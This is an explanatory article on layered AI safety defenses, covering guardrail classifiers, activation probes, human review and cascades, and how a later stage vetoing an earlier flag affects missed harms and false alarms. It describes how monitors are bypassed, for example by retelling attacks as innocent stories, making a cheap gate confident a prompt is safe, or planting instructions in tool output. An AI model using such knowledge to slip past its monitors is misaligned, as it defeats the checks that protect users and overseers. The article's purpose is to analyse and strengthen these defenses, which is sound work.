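# When a later safety filter can overrule an earlier detector in layered AI defenses

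## Detectors, flags and the two kinds of error

A layered AI defense is a series of checks that an operator places around an AI system to stop it from helping anyone do harm. Operators build them because training does not make a model refuse every dangerous request, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Each check, or stage, examines an input, an output or an action, then flags it if it looks harmful or clears it if it looks safe. In many of these systems, a later stage can also veto an earlier flag, which makes the system continue as if the flag had never been raised. How much harm a veto lets through depends on a few quantities also used in medical screening, where doctors look for something rare with a test that can both miss real cases and raise false alarms.

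### One exchange, four stages

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a piece of web software. The question is harmless, but it resembles a request for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting such requests, gives almost the same example.

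An input check screens the question before the chatbot's model processes it. The check is usually a guardrail model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes this kind of model as a classifier that only decides whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Blocking the question at this point also saves the cost of running the main model.

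If the question passes, the model starts to process it and produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. Kramár's team trains its probes on activations from prompts already labeled harmful or harmless. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

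An output classifier then checks the answer, mainly to catch harmful replies to innocent-looking requests. Because coded language can make an answer look harmless on its own, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now gives its classifier the question and the answer together.

The human reviewer is the last layer and often sees a session only after it has finished. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies AI agents that use software tools and that an attacker can control by planting instructions in the tools' output. A detector scores each session after it ends, and an alert sends the session to an analyst, so the number of alerts determines the analyst's workload.

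### A million exchanges

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The prevalence, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is 0.01%. One detector screens every exchange. Its sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and has a miss rate of 5%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, is 1%.

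| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each describe a single column of the table. Someone who receives a flag needs to know the probability of harm given that flag, which comes from a row. This is the predictive value of a flag, or precision. Here, 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, so precision is about 0.94%.

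The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives it for medical screening. With sensitivity *a*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

predictive value = *a p* / (*a p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

The same result is easier to follow in odds. A flag is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 times as probable for a harmful case as for a harmless one, and this number is called the flag's likelihood ratio. Before the detector runs, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 95, which gives 95 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 105. The flag raises the probability of harm almost a hundredfold, but harm remains unlikely because the initial probability was so low.

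A verdict of "not flagged" also has a likelihood ratio, 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. It lowers the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. Harmful exchanges are so rare at this prevalence that unflagged traffic would look safe even if the detector never flagged anything, so the miss rate is the more useful figure.

### Rare harms and false flags

The predictive value falls so far because harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. The size of the effect depends on how common the harm is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries, broadly defined, at roughly 8% of all queries to deployed chatbots, and at that rate 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Narrower harms are much rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have a conversation in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning,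 according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. For a harm that rare, about 1 flag in 8 would be correct. The 0.01% in the running example is an assumption, chosen to represent something rarer still, such as a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. Operators publish very little about how often such attempts occur.

Test sets tend to hide this effect. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. If half the cases were harmful, 99 in 100 flags from the detector in the running example would be correct. In their own measurements, one detector ranked an attack above a normal session about 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the attack rate still at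 2%, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on the share of harmless sessions built to resemble attacks.

### Why a stricter threshold does not solve it

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but can also let more attacks through, because the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap. The student's question about Equifax scores higher than a request for a cake recipe, and a well-disguised attack may score lower than the student's question. In that case, no threshold can catch the attack without also flagging the student.

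*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured this trade-off at six thresholds for a guardrail model. The study set each threshold to give a particular false-alarm rate on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It measured recall on 105 requests that the guarded model had answered, both for the guardrail model as released and for a version with extra training. The table below applies those rates to the million exchanges.

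| False-alarm rate | False flags | Harms missed out of 100, guard as released | Harms missed out of 100, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 53 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 92 | 19 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 76 | 11 |
| 2% | 19,998 | 55 | 5 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 38 | 4 |
| 10% | 99,990 | 32 | 2 |

Even the strictest setting leaves 1,000 false flags, and at that setting the guard as released catches nothing. In the running example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to less than 0.01% for half of the flags to be right, with sensitivity still at 95%. Extra training helps far more than moving the threshold because it separates the two groups' scores better, though the scores still overlap.

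In some guardrail models, the threshold depends on how a label is interpreted. Alibaba's Qwen Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and somebody has to decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, found that counting it as unsafe raised recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and cut precision from 89.12% to 68.79%. They judge the trade worthwhile, and it looks that way on their benchmark, where 54.7% of the samples are unsafe. But their counts also imply that this setting flags about 46% of the safe samples, a false-alarm rate that isn't obvious from the precision figure. The rate would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benchmark samples are snippets of web text, many of them borderline.

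The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for everyday prompts and 5 on misses. In the running example, these weights treat one missed harm as equal to about 1,000 false alarms, even though the weight on false alarms is ten times larger. This is because the weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is a single exchange.

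### How good are the detectors of 2026?

The assumed 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate are within reach of the best current detectors on favorable material, but optimistic for most other detectors. The probe that Kramár's team selected for further tests missed 8.58% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. In the running example, those rates give about 91 true flags and 7,000 false ones, so 1 flag in 78 is correct. The false-alarm rate rose to 6.71% on harmless security questions like the student's, and the miss rate rose to 42.46% when another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories.

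Guardrail models that cover many kinds of harm raise more false alarms. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on prompts, models' written-out reasoning and final answers. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on final answers, missing 10.60% of unsafe ones and flagging 14.76% of safe ones. At PolyGuard's rates, the million exchanges would produce about 91,000 false flags, or about a thousand for every true one.

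False-alarm rates vary even more with the choice of harmless material. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail model from Meta, flagged only 0.06% to 0.07% of the material in five plainly harmless collections, including school mathematics and programming exercises. The versions of the guardrail in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries from actual users, which are messier. An assumed rate of 1% lies between these results, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

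Miss rates depend just as heavily on the type of harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that, with false alarms held to at most 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% to 89% of cases in which a user splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, but about half of cases in which an agent reads material containing planted instructions.

One published probe has lower rates of both errors than the detector in the running example. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It was trained at Anthropic for a single domain, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At a threshold that refuses 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks in a stored collection succeeded. The narrow domain surely helps, and stored attacks are easier to catch than ones that an opponent adapts to the detector. Even so, in the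 running example this probe would raise about 1,000 false flags and about 99 true ones, so roughly 10 flags in 11 would still be false.

### Why operators add a stage that can cancel flags

An operator with 10,094 flags, of which only 95 are real harms, has poor options. Blocking everything the detector flags means refusing 9,999 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. Sending every flag to a person, at two minutes each, takes about 336 hours per million exchanges, and the reviewer would dismiss more than a hundred cases for each real one. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more harms.

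A further check on the flagged cases looks much better. It processes only 1% of the traffic, so it can be slow and expensive, and it starts from odds of 1 to 105 instead of 1 to 9,999. In Balayla's model of repeated testing, a second flag from an equally good and fully independent detector multiplies the odds by 95 again, which raises the predictive value from under 1% to about 47%. A third flag would raise it to nearly 99%. Balayla warns that repeating the same test on the same case may not give independent results, and recommends using a different test where one exists.

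The first detector can tolerate more false alarms when that further check follows it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its two-stage design. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the probe in that design passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system finally refuses 0.05%. Software security has a similar arrangement, with a person making the second check. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested language models as detectors of harmful code in shared software. Recall fell below one half in 1.6% of the configurations, while precision fell below one half in 51%. The study concludes that a human must confirm every flag before anyone acts on it.

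*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) placed a language model at the end of a pipeline that detects computer intrusions and let it dismiss alerts from the earlier stages. With Google's Gemini 4 in that role, false alarms fell from 13.3 to 3.3 a day, and the model dismissed none of the real attacks that the earlier stages had found. A smaller, cheaper model cut false alarms to 6.7 a day but also dismissed one real attack.

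## What it means for a later stage to veto an earlier one

A later stage B has a veto over an earlier stage A if, whenever A flags a case and B clears it, the system acts as if A had not flagged it. The smaller language model that dismissed a real intrusion had a veto because the pipeline treated its judgment as final.

The definition is based on behavior, so an engineer can test for a veto without trusting the design documents. The engineer reruns the cases that A flags and B clears, this time with A's flag switched off, and compares the results. If they are the same, B has a veto. The engineer has to specify which action the test covers. For example, if the system delivers a message but still logs A's flag, B has a veto over blocking but not over logging.

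### Four rules for two verdicts

Suppose each stage can only flag or clear, and the system blocks when both flag and allows when both clear. The designer still has to choose whether to block or allow in each of the two kinds of disagreement, which leaves four possible rules.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supplies numbers for them. Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on a user's computer, can ask the user to approve each command or, in auto mode, leave the decision to a classifier. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, each of which included one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, including 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers approved. The other two counts follow by subtraction. In the table, A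 is the classifier and B is the tester.

| A | B | AND: both must flag | OR: either may flag | B decides alone | A decides alone | Dangerous commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Block | Block | Block | Block | 137 |
| Flags | Clears | Allow | Block | Allow | Block | 800 |
| Clears | Flags | Allow | Block | Block | Allow | 6 |
| Clears | Clears | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | 110 |
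| **Total blocked** | | 137 | 943 | 143 | 937 | 1,053 |

The row in which A flags and B clears shows whether B has a veto. B has one under AND and when it decides alone. When B decides alone, unlike under AND, it can also block something A missed.

Nobody combined the two verdicts in the experiment, so the totals are only what each rule would have produced. They suggest that letting the testers veto the classifier would have cut blocked commands from 937 to at most 143. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the testers were clicking through routine prompts, and a person who knew that a classifier had flagged a command would presumably look harder at it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run single commands, so people pay more attention to some prompts than to others.

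### Vetoes, gates, referrals and added blocks

A veto is easy to confuse with a gate, in which B never sees the cases A doesn't flag, so A's decision to pass them is final. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a gate on requests for help with biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A classifier that needs little compute scored every prompt, and the system treated prompts below a threshold as harmless and sent the rest to a larger model. They warn that an attacker can bypass the stronger model by making the weaker one confident that a prompt is safe. This attack doesn't involve a veto, because the weaker model raises no flag for the stronger one to cancel.

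A design meant to prevent the most serious error can still leave that error uncorrected. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a system that looks for cyberattacks and faults in water networks. In its simpler version, a benign verdict from a fast screen closes the case, and everything else goes to a slower judge. The paper's reason for this design is that dismissing a real attack is the most serious mistake. But if the fast screen wrongly calls an attack benign, no later stage can correct it. The stricter version closes a case only if a second judge also reaches a benign verdict, and sends all other cases to a language model for review. The system never treats a missing answer from the fast screen as a benign verdict.

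In a referral, A's flag sends the case to B for review and has no other effect. Claude Code lets developers write "ask" rules that work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that matches an ask rule goes to a function that the developer supplies, which can approve or deny it. The function has a veto because it decides the case it receives. A referral doesn't always include a veto, though. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a probe to decide which exchanges get a closer look, then counts the probe's score again in the final decision, so a second classifier that finds the exchange harmless may still fail to cancel the probe's flag.

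Some later stages can add a block but not remove one. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers, has a language model sort users' posts into "safe", "review" and "block". Fixed rules then search each post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and a match can only move the verdict to "block". In the recipe's example, the model labels a friendly product review "safe", but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. Temporal calls this an override. People also use that word for canceling a flag, even though canceling a flag can only increase misses and adding a block can only reduce them.

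Similarly, a later rule cannot veto a block in Claude Code's permission system. The program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and Anthropic specifies that the first match decides. If a user denies all commands to a cloud service but allows one of them, that command is still blocked because the deny rule matches first.

### The usual cascade is an AND rule

In most two-stage defenses, the first stage uses little compute and screens everything, while the second uses more compute and examines only what the first one flags. Kramár and colleagues trace this design, called a cascade, to a 2001 method by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a layer that used little compute quickly threw out most of the candidates.

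A cascade contains both a gate and a veto. If A clears a case, the system allows it without running B. If A flags the case but B clears it, B vetoes the flag and the system allows the case. The system blocks a case only if both flag it, which corresponds to the AND column of the table.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a two-stage cascade, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The first stage is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer, and is instructed to lean toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage gets the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

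| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so every miss it adds is a flag it canceled. It canceled flags on about 39 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks and about 5 of the 52 real actions, which are a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

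Anthropic acknowledges that the second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, described the same design as a gain in protection, reporting that sending risky actions to deeper analysis "improves recall for edge cases". An AND rule can't improve recall over either of its own stages, because it blocks only what both of them flag. The claim might hold against a single fast classifier with a threshold strict enough to bring its false alarms down to 0.4%. Such a classifier could well miss more than 17%, but Anthropic's post has no figures for it.

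Cunningham and Peng's team found both effects in their experiments on weapons prompts. A lightweight classifier and a large model together often did slightly better overall than the large model alone when the classifier's threshold was low, because the classifier removed many harmless prompts that the large model would have flagged. The pair could do worse than the classifier alone when the threshold was high.

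A designer can also have the second stage examine what the first stage cleared rather than what it flagged. If a flag from either stage is enough to block, the system follows an OR rule, and the second stage can only add blocks. The two designs are easy to confuse because both pass cases from a stage that uses little compute to one that uses more.

### Hard cases

An exemption from a block rule is a veto over that rule, even if it is only a few lines in a prompt and wouldn't appear as a stage in a diagram. Claude Code's classifier, for example, checks an action against a list of block rules and then against a list of exceptions, such as installing a software package that the project already declares. An exception applies when a block rule matches but Anthropic considers the action benign. An operator who ignores flags on replies shorter than fifty words has also created a veto.

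The same exemption placed before the detector is a gate. Claude Code also has gates for reading and searching files, so those actions never reach the classifier. Either placement can let the same actions through, but only an exemption applied after detection lets the operator record the flag it canceled.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which cover actions the classifier is supposed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. The user can still overrule a hard deny by switching out of auto mode or running the command by hand.

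Some systems rewrite a flagged answer and send the new version. This has the same effect as a veto if the rewrite changes a few words but leaves the dangerous instructions intact. A rewrite that removes the harm isn't a veto, because the user would have received the original if A had not flagged the answer. Running A again on the new text is a weak check, since a rewrite can remove the wording that A relies on and keep the harm. The Gemini probe described earlier missed over 42% of attacks after another model had retold them as innocent stories.

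When Claude Code's agent reads a web page that seems to contain planted instructions, a probe adds a warning but still passes the page along. The agent then decides how much weight to give the warning, so in effect the model under attack can veto the detector meant to protect it. Anthropic compensates with the classifier described above, which judges the agent's next action without seeing the page.

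**Delays and unopened queues.** If a reviewer never opens the queue, the outcome depends on how the system handles unanswered flags. If it holds each flagged action until someone answers, the flag stands, though the delay may be expensive. If it lets the action run after an hour without an answer, the timer overrules the flag. If it runs the action at once and reviews it later, it cannot block the action, and a reviewer who confirms the flag the next day can only limit the damage. The comparison used to test for a veto must therefore cover the period in which a block could still prevent the harm.

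Claude Code normally prompts the user for a decision after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When it runs without a user present, it ends the process instead.

Some systems average the stages' scores and block an action when the average reaches a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, A and B count equally, and the threshold is 0.5. If A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the action goes ahead. If B gives 0.2 instead, the average is 0.55 and the system blocks the action, although B alone would have cleared it both times. B has a veto only when its score is low enough relative to A's. The strict definition, with its "whenever", doesn't cover this case, and it is more useful to ask how low B's score must be to cancel a given score from A.

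### Where the terms come from

Medical statisticians had names for these rules long before anyone built classifiers for chatbots. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) also calls AND "believe the negative" and OR "believe the positive". Under each rule, a doctor trusts the named result when two tests disagree. Both terms appear among the keywords of *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989).

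Medical screening programs use both rules. One strategy for finding latent tuberculosis starts with a skin test and gives a blood test only to people whose skin test is positive. HIV programs do much the same. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one. Repeated screening for prostate cancer can follow the opposite rule. *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests* (2003) treats a man's series of blood tests as positive if any one of them is, so a normal result one year doesn't cancel a high one from the year before.

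Doctors can also give everyone both tests at once, which statisticians call parallel testing. If they require two positives, the diagnoses are the same as when they stop after a negative first test. Stopping early saves money and spares patients a procedure, but no one learns what the second test would have found in the people who skipped it. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that an insensitive first test harms the whole sequence, however good the second test is.

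Under a third rule, "believe the extreme", only people with an unclear first result take the second test, so a clear positive stands. Cunningham and Peng's team suggest an equivalent for AI safeguards, in which the first classifier would sort prompts into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and pass on only the unsure ones. The second stage then couldn't veto the first one's most confident flags.

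Economists studied the same contrast in organizations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging people who judge projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a polyarchy, each office can approve projects on its own, so one that the first office rejects can still go ahead at the second. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Their follow-up, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), adds committees and examines how many members should have to agree. This allows rules between the two extremes, such as blocking when two of three detectors flag.

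Applying the comparison to a safety system requires deciding what counts as approval. An AND cascade blocks only if both stages approve the block, so it is a hierarchy for blocking. It is a polyarchy for letting things through, because either stage can clear them alone. People often take a cascade for extra protection, perhaps because a bank or hospital usually requires a second signature before a risky act, whereas an AND cascade requires the second approval before it can act on a warning and block.

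## How misses add up along a chain

An AND cascade blocks an exchange only if every stage flags it, so each added stage is another chance for a harmful exchange to get through. Three stages that each miss 5% of harmful exchanges miss 14.3% together if all three have to flag and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to block, they miss 0.0125%. Independence means that a harmful exchange missed by one stage is no more likely than other harmful exchanges to get past the next, and likewise for false alarms on harmless ones. Real stages often share errors, so these figures are only a baseline.

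### Formulas for independent stages

Number the stages from 1 to *n*, and give each one a sensitivity *a* and a false-alarm rate *f*. Under AND, the system catches a harmful exchange only if stage 1 flags it, stage 2 flags it, and so on to the end. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so

sensitivity = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

miss rate = 1 − (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

false-alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ.

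Under OR, the system misses a harmful exchange only if every stage misses it, and it leaves a harmless exchange alone only if every stage clears it:

miss rate = (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ).

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas for medical tests. The table applies them to the running example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Every stage has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. The fractions are long-run averages.

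| Stages | AND: harms missed | AND: false flags | OR: harms missed | OR: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9,999 | 5 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 100 | 0.25 | 19,898 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 1 | 0.0125 | 29,698 |

When the miss rates are small, the total miss rate under AND is close to their sum. For three stages that each miss 5%, the sum is 15%, slightly more than the actual 14.3%, because adding the rates counts an exchange twice if two stages would both miss it. Ten such stages would together miss 40%. False alarms build up the same way under OR.

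A majority rule avoids both problems if the errors are independent. If the system has three of these stages and blocks whenever at least two flag, the formula in Böttcher's paper gives a miss rate of 0.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, both far lower than for one stage alone. A majority rule isn't possible with only two stages. There are 16 ways to turn two verdicts into one decision, and Böttcher and his coauthors note that only three are efficient: AND, OR, and using one of the two tests alone. Every other rule does worse on one kind of error without doing better on the other.

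### A second stage in the running example

We now add a second stage, B, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. These rates are close to the 89% and 5% implied by Anthropic's figures for real actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

Under AND, B receives the 95 harmful exchanges that A flagged and flags 85.5 of them. It also flags about 500 of A's 9,999 false alarms. The system misses the 5 harmful exchanges that A missed and the 9.5 that B cleared, or 14.5 in all.

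| Rule | Harms caught | Harms missed | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| B alone, on all traffic | 90 | 10 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| AND | 85.5 | 14.5 | 500 | 14.6% |
| OR, on all traffic | 99.5 | 0.5 | 59,494 | 0.17% |

The veto nearly triples the misses and removes 95% of the false flags. The OR rule almost eliminates the misses but leaves the operator with about 59,500 false flags, six times as many as A raised alone.

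An AND cascade also needs less computation than an OR system, because it runs B only on the 10,094 exchanges that A flagged. An OR system has to run B on the 989,906 that A cleared, about 98 times as many.

A flag from B has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, notes that the likelihood ratios of independent stages multiply. Two flags therefore multiply the odds of harm by 95 × 18 = 1,710, from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 6.

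*Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (Balayla, 2020) gives a formula for a positive test followed by a negative one. Here, the formula gives a 99.9% probability that a flag canceled by B was a false alarm. About 1 in every 1,000 canceled flags is therefore a harmful exchange, ten times the rate in the traffic as a whole. Whether to accept those cancellations depends on how serious each kind of error is.

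### Why a veto cannot raise sensitivity at fixed thresholds

With both thresholds fixed, the pair's sensitivity is at most A's, whether or not the two detectors' errors are independent. A alone would block every harmful exchange it flags. With B as a second stage under AND, the system blocks only the exchanges that both flag, so B can remove exchanges from the set A would block but can't add any.

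By the same argument with the stages swapped, the pair can't exceed B's sensitivity either. Adding a third stage, or any number of further stages, can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

The sensitivity of the pair is *a* × *c*, where *a* is A's sensitivity and *c* is B's conditional sensitivity, the share of the harmful exchanges A flags that B also flags. Since *c* can't exceed 1, *a* × *c* can't exceed *a*, and the two are equal only if B never clears a harmful exchange that A flagged. Fanshawe and colleagues list the same inequality for medical tests, along with its counterpart for false alarms, which a veto can't increase.

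The proof doesn't cover a B that decides alone, because the harms it catches that A missed may outnumber the ones it lets through.

*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* states, citing a textbook by Pepe, that the sensitivity under AND can't fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus 1. For A and B, that is 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 85%. However their errors are related, the pair misses between 10 and 15 of the 100 harmful exchanges. The 14.5 expected if their errors are independent is close to the worst case.

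These limits use B's sensitivity on all harmful cases, given the same task and input. Engineers often know only how a model performs in a different role, which can be a poor guide. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner that looks for security holes in websites, followed by a language model that could dismiss its findings. Of the 200 test cases on two practice sites, 87 were real vulnerabilities. The scanner found 70 of these and raised 21 false alarms. A program then repeated each suspicious request, and the language model, GLM-4, judged from the site's response whether the vulnerability was real.

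| | Real vulnerabilities reported (of 87) | False alarms (of 113) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 70 (80.5%) | 21 (18.6%) |
| GLM-4 alone | 87 (100%) | 96 (85.0%) |
| Scanner, then GLM-4 | 54 (62.1%) | 11 (9.7%) |

As a verifier, GLM-4 dismissed 16 of the scanner's 70 correct findings while removing 10 false ones, a conditional sensitivity of 77%. Multiplying the scanner's and GLM-4's standalone sensitivities would have predicted no misses beyond the scanner's own, because GLM-4 caught everything when it worked alone, which was a different task from verifying.

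The results behind the average also differed widely by type of attack. All 10 of the false alarms that GLM-4 removed concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, but it also dismissed 13 of the 18 real vulnerabilities of that type. For cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page, it dismissed 3 of 16 real vulnerabilities and none of the 4 false alarms, so the veto removed only correct detections. With only 21 false alarms in the experiment, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the veto could not have raised sensitivity above the scanner's own.

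The veto did more harm when one verdict covered several findings. The scanner groups its 91 findings into about 30 alerts, and the false findings shared about five alerts with real ones. When the models judged whole alerts, the best setting removed 9 false alarms but also 25 real vulnerabilities, which left the pair with a sensitivity of 51.7%.

### Loosening the first threshold

An operator can still have a good reason to add a veto, because the proof compares the pair with A at the same threshold, and the operator can change A's threshold when adding B. Since B will remove most of the false alarms, the operator can set A to flag more, which catches more harm but also raises more false alarms for B to remove.

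Suppose the operator can handle about 500 false flags per million exchanges, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If A works alone, it needs a strict threshold to stay within that limit, and we assume it then catches 70% of harmful exchanges. With B behind it, A can run at a false-alarm rate of 1% and catch 95%. B cancels enough false flags to bring the overall rate back to 0.05%, but it also cancels 9.5 correct flags per 100 harmful exchanges. The pair therefore catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges and misses 14.5%, down from the 30% that A misses alone.

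The 70% is an assumption, but the guardrail model's results at two thresholds, described earlier, suggest that gains of this size are plausible. With extra training, that model caught 47 of 100 harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 95 at a rate of 2%. If B followed it at the looser setting and kept its assumed rates, the pair would catch 85.5 at an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 47 for the guardrail alone at the same rate.

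Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, built a face detector on this principle. It checks about 50,000 regions of an image, and at most a few dozen contain a face, so false alarms are the main problem, as they are for rare harms. They trained each stage for a very high detection rate and tolerated many false alarms. One of their early filters almost never missed a face but let through half of everything else. The full 38-stage cascade found over 90% of faces and raised one false alarm per million regions.

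For 90% of faces to survive 38 stages, each stage has to pass on about 99.7% of the faces that reach it, on average. If each passed on 95%, the cascade would find only 14% of them. But each stage can let through about 70% of the regions without a face, which would be very loose for a detector working alone, and the cascade will still reach one false alarm per million.

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends following a sensitive test with a specific one, as in HIV testing, partly because neither test then has to be perfect. Its example pairs a first test of 95% sensitivity with a second of 80%. By the article's formula, the pair detects 76% of infections, so adding the second test improves specificity but raises the share of missed infections from 5% to 24%.

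### What the looser threshold has to deliver

The argument depends on the operator loosening A. If the operator adds B and leaves A at the strict setting, the pair catches 70% × 90% = 63% of the harm. False flags fall from 500 to 25, but the operator could already handle 500, so it gains very little in return for the extra misses.

Loosening A also has to catch enough new harmful exchanges to make up for the ones B cancels. In the example, A flags 25 more of the 100 harmful exchanges at the looser setting. B cancels 7 of the 70 that A was already catching, so it has to flag at least 7 of the 25 new ones to offset that loss. B may fall short despite its 90% sensitivity, because the 25 scored too low for A's strict threshold and many will be well-disguised attacks. If B misses them for the same reasons that A scored them low, the 90% won't apply to them.

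B's false-alarm rate also has to stay low on the exchanges A flags. The harmless exchanges that reach B are ones A wrongly flagged, such as the student's question about the Equifax breach, and B may be more likely to flag them too. If B flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, the pair would raise about 2,000 false flags per million exchanges, four times what the operator can handle.

Loosening A's setting also increases the workload for the next stage. A raises about 570 flags per million exchanges at the strict setting and 10,094 at the loose one. A second classifier can handle the increase at some extra cost. Human reviewers may not be able to, and their sensitivity will drop if they are tired or rushed.

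A chain can't catch more than B would alone, however loose A's threshold is. An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 5% could run only the guardrail with extra training and catch 96% of the harmful requests. An AND chain that ends in a stage with 90% sensitivity can catch at most 90%. Loosening A's threshold helps most when the limit on false alarms is tight, as it usually is when harms are rare.

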